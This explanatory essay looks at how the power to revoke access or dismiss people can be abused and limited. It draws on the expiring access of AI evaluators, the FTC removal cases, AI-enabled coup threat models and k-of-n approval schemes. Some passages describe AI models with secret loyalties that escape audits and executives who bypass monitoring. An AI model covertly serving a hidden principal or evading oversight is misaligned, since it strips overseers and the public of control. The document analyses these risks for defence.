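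Access that expires protects the developer's secrets, but it also gives the developer a quiet way to get rid of a critical evaluator. If METR's access ends every three months and OpenAI decides whether to renew it, OpenAI could respond to an embarrassing report by letting the access end. METR would know this while writing the report. They could avoid this problem by having each login expire after a day or a week but appointing the evaluator for a fixed term of, say, three years. The developer would then have to keep renewing the logins during that term unless an independent body agreed that the evaluator had broken the security rules.

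## Limits on the authority that can revoke and remove

An AI developer that lets a critical evaluator's access lapse is using a security measure against someone who was supposed to check it. Rulers and employers can misuse rotation, reshuffling, revocation and removal in the same way. The argument against strengthening these mechanisms is that they make holders obey whoever controls them, and that authority may be corrupt or usurped, so stronger mechanisms can make abuse easier.

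### A ruler who dismisses honest auditors

Suppose a ruler is stealing from the treasury and one auditor in five would help him hide it. If he has to keep the first auditor he appoints, he has a 20% chance of getting one who will help. If he can dismiss auditors at will, he can keep replacing them until he gets one who will, which takes five appointments on average. He may need fewer, because an honest auditor who has watched two predecessors lose their jobs may stop asking questions. He could also reshuffle an honest auditor to the fisheries ministry, or leave her in the post and revoke her access to the treasury's accounts.

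Fixed rotation would not help him. If the law replaces the auditor every June and an independent body chooses the successor by lot, he can't dismiss an auditor who discovers the theft in March. The first premise is true of mechanisms that a ruler can use whenever he likes, but much less true of those that follow a schedule he can't change. Even the right to dismiss people at will doesn't guarantee obedience, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

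The second premise is hard to deny, but auditors can be corrupt too. Suppose the power to dismiss auditors at will saves $10 million under an honest ruler, who uses it against corrupt auditors, and costs $90 million under a corrupt ruler. The power is then worth having only if the ruler is more than 90% likely to be honest. If the two amounts were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

As for the third premise, a corrupt ruler doesn't always need the legal procedure. He may bribe or threaten an auditor he can't dismiss, and then a cumbersome procedure mainly hinders his honest successors. A mechanism can also be strong without being easy to abuse. For example, a computer system could close an account within a second of receiving a valid order but require three people to give that order.

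### Protection from dismissal

Many countries limit the power to remove certain officials. Officials with fixed terms are appointed for a set number of years. A for-cause rule allows dismissal only for listed reasons, such as neglect of duty. Judicial tenure gives even stronger protection. Most US federal judges can serve for life unless Congress removes them by impeachment.

A fixed term gives little protection by itself. In 1789 James Madison proposed one for the Comptroller of the Treasury, who settled the government's accounts, but his plan would have let the president remove the comptroller early and required the Senate's consent for reappointment. Under a similar rule, a thieving ruler could still dismiss an honest auditor. The Senate could refuse to approve a dishonest replacement, but the ruler might then leave the post empty, and nobody would check the accounts.

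A for-cause rule protects the auditor better, but only if someone other than the ruler decides whether the cause is real. Otherwise he can falsely accuse her of neglect and dismiss her.

Protecting auditors from dismissal also protects the lazy and corrupt ones. A ruler who knows he can't dismiss an auditor later has more reason to choose a friend at the start, and a friend with a ten-year term could keep hiding the theft after the ruler has left office.

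### The president and the agency heads

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A president could still expect to fill about three of the five seats in a four-year term without dismissing anyone, so the limit on removal mostly delayed presidential control rather than preventing it.

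In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of those causes. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a broader campaign to replace agency leaders seen as liberal with loyalists. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts because the Supreme Court had upheld the same rule in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The Supreme Court overruled that precedent six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

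Chief Justice Roberts argued for the majority that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president. In his view, commissioners who make rules, judge cases and sue companies are using the president's power, so the president must be able to remove them. Voters can then hold the president responsible for what the commissioners do. Roberts also doubted that protecting officials from removal makes them independent, since they often become more subservient to Congress.

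Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that some decisions, such as those on nuclear energy and the money supply, should also depend on expertise and the public good, whoever is in office. She pointed out that no clause of the Constitution specifically addresses removal, and that Congress has created such agencies since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The justices disagreed mainly about what the Constitution allows, so the ruling does not settle whether protection from dismissal produces better government.

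Accountability is a weaker argument for letting a president remove auditors than for letting him remove commissioners. Voters who dislike an FTC rule can blame the president for it, but they can't punish him for a theft that no auditor reported. An official whose job is to check the ruler therefore has a better claim to protection from removal than one who carries out his policies.

Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but warned about the result. Congress had given the agencies power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls that power too. A business he dislikes might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. Congress can't easily take the power back, because the president can veto the bill. Gorsuch wants the courts to return lawmaking to Congress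 and private disputes to independent judges and juries. This would reduce the harm a president could do by filling the agencies with loyalists, without protecting anyone from dismissal.

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, however, the Court upheld for-cause protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service. Trump had claimed to have cause for dismissing one governor, Lisa Cook, but his administration had not let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). A hearing makes it harder for a ruler to invent a cause. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before upheld an order blocking a president's removal of an executive officer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If he is right, American courts have little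 experience of enforcing such protection against a president.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Even a dictator who can dismiss officials relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, argues that AI systems that outperformed human experts could replace these people. If those systems obeyed one person, that person could take power with few or no human supporters, even in an established democracy. The argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and much of it assumes that governments and armies deploy such AI widely.

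Suppose a ruler needs ten commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If ten copies of one AI model replace them, the model has a 20% chance of refusing, and every copy makes the same decision, the chance that all ten obey is 80%. Real commanders influence each other, so their decisions are not independent, but copies of a model have far more in common.

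AI could also make purges easier. With capable AI replacements, a ruler could dismiss his generals without losing their skill, and the dismissed generals would have fewer followers to lead in a revolt.

Sceptics can question whether the need for cooperation was ever much of a check. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought acknowledges that a few battalions have sometimes been enough. AI would weaken this check less in countries where soldiers already obey orders to carry out a coup than in mature democracies, where coups are rare because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same.

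It is also uncertain how fully AI could replace people. Somebody has to supply the electricity and repair the machines, and an AI system that writes software can't yet police a street. The best current evidence comes from AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its software. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction of research and make major decisions, such as whether to release a model. These figures depend on what companies choose to disclose, and they are weak evidence about armies. But they suggest that an AI company's chief executive may soon need the cooperation of far fewer engineers.

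Another objection to the premise that AI would obey one person is that developers can train models to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values the company wants its model to have. One passage, quoted in the *California Law Review* article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

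But Anthropic wrote this rule and can change it. An article in Lawfare argues that a true constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, and that Anthropic's document is not meant to do this. Making the document hard to amend would bring it closer to a real constitution, but thezvi argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is obviously too early for that, because people will find mistakes and circumstances will change. Protecting rules from change, like protecting auditors from removal, keeps bad ones in place along with good ones.

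A model trained to refuse orders can stay under human control if it refuses to take part but doesn't resist when someone revokes its access. A soldier can likewise refuse to fire and still hand over his rifle. However, a ruler could then replace the model with a more obedient one, so refusal only delays him unless other people control the replacement.

### Secret loyalty

People can object to an AI system that openly obeys one person, but they may not notice a *secret loyalty*, in which a model covertly serves a particular party. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls that party the "principal" and defines the loyalty as one that operators, auditors and users don't know about. Researchers have trained experimental models whose secret loyalties escaped some audits.

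In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) argues that a secretly loyal model could cause a catastrophe only if it serves its principal as intended, hides its loyalty from its overseers, and has enough ability and access to act on it. He expects all three conditions to hold within a few years, though he is least sure about concealment. He worries most about governments and the leaders of AI companies. If AI systems build their own successors, a disloyal system could pass its loyalty on to later models, including those that armies use.

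Even so, Banerjee thinks that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than *misalignment*, in which a model develops aims that nobody intended. He gives five reasons:

- A method of creating a secret loyalty may leave traces that defenders can learn to recognise by studying the method themselves. He considers this possible but not necessarily likely.
- The culprit will probably have to tell an AI system what to do, so defenders can monitor people's messages. However, he also warns that senior executives may be able to bypass monitoring.
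- One person is unlikely to compromise every developer, so models from different companies can check each other. This fails if one company gets far ahead, which he thinks is more likely than not.
- Once defenders identify the culprit, they can shut that person out and retrain the model. It is much harder to shut out a foreign government.
- There are few plausible principals. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, or 500 to 2,000 if he includes everyone with access to training, and auditors can test a model for loyalty to each.

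The last advantage depends on accurate tests. If auditors test for loyalty to 2,000 people and 1% of the tests give a false alarm, about 20 innocent people will come under suspicion. Checking one company's model against others also raises the chance that at least one model in use has a secret loyalty. If each of three models has an independent 5% chance of having one, the chance that at least two do is only 0.7%, but the chance that at least one does is 14%. A government that uses all three therefore has to make sure that no single model can do serious harm.

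The position paper also counts the existence of a specific principal as an advantage for defenders. Both works make arguments about what defenders could do, but Banerjee is not confident that developers are doing it. The advantages he describes are weakest against a chief executive, who may control the monitoring, choose the auditors and dismiss whoever investigates.

### Dividing the power

The power to remove people is harder to abuse when no one person holds all of it. One way to divide it is to separate suspension from dismissal. For example, a ruler might be able to suspend an auditor for two weeks, but only an independent court could dismiss her. He could then act quickly against an auditor who was destroying records, but an honest one would get a hearing before she could be dismissed. The law would have to limit repeated suspensions, or he could keep her out permanently without dismissing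 her. Someone he didn't choose should do her work while she is suspended.

Another way is *k*-of-*n* approval, in which any *k* of *n* key holders must agree before an order takes effect. If each is independently available with probability *p*, the chance that enough of them are available is

Σ C(*n*, *i*)·*p*^*i*·(1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders out of *n*. With five holders who are each available 90% of the time, requiring three gives 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905, or about 99.1%. The table also shows how likely it is that enough holders would join in an abuse if each had an independent 10% chance of being willing.

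| Approvals required out of five | Chance that enough holders are available | Chance that enough would join an abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring all five holders to approve an order almost rules out abuse, but an urgent order would fail 41% of the time because at least one holder was unavailable. A single corrupt holder could also protect an accomplice by refusing to approve the dismissal. When three approvals are enough, it takes three corrupt holders to force through a bad order or block a good one.

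These figures depend on the holders' independence. If the ruler appoints all five and can dismiss them at will, he can replace them until three agree with him. Different bodies should therefore appoint the holders, who may also need protection from dismissal. Holders who share offices or networks can also become unavailable together. If one fault made all five unavailable 5% of the time, the three-of-five rule would work only about 94% of the time.

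Forethought recommends a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons. Several people would have to approve orders to a large group of weapons. Bigger changes in objectives would need more approvals, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Armies would also buy from several suppliers that relied on different AI developers, so that one disloyal model could not control all their weapons.

Congress could divide power within agencies in a similar way. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to agree. If the FTC needed four votes, members of one party could not act alone. The law would have to specify four votes rather than four fifths of the members still serving. Otherwise, a president could dismiss his opponents and let the remaining members decide unanimously. Such rules could slow an agency down or leave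 it unable to act.

In an emergency there may be no time to find three key holders, so any one of the five could have the right to revoke access immediately, with an automatic review by the full group within, say, three days. The rules must also set what happens if the reviewers don't decide in time. An auditor's access should probably return, because otherwise the ruler could keep her out by delaying the review. A suspected AI agent's access should probably stay revoked, because an unnecessary outage is usually less harmful than a dangerous agent. Since this default would let any one key holder cause an outage, reviewers should also be able to withdraw the emergency right from someone who misuses it.

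Reviewers need records that the ruler can't rewrite. Every order to suspend, revoke or dismiss could go into a log, with copies held by a court, the legislature and an outside auditor. If the log contains secrets, they can keep only its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. If anyone later changes the file, it will almost certainly no longer match the code. Forethought recommends storing fingerprints of a model's weights in several places immediately after training to detect later tampering. A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty added to the model before the fingerprint was taken, or an order never entered in the log.

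Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but expects some to survive because a government can't on its own change its contract with an AI supplier, and other powerful people will resist losing their share of control. Some leaders might also try to seize power only if it were easy. Nobody has tested these arguments on a government with highly capable AI. A ruler who controlled the courts could break the contract, but at that point he would still need help from people who could refuse.
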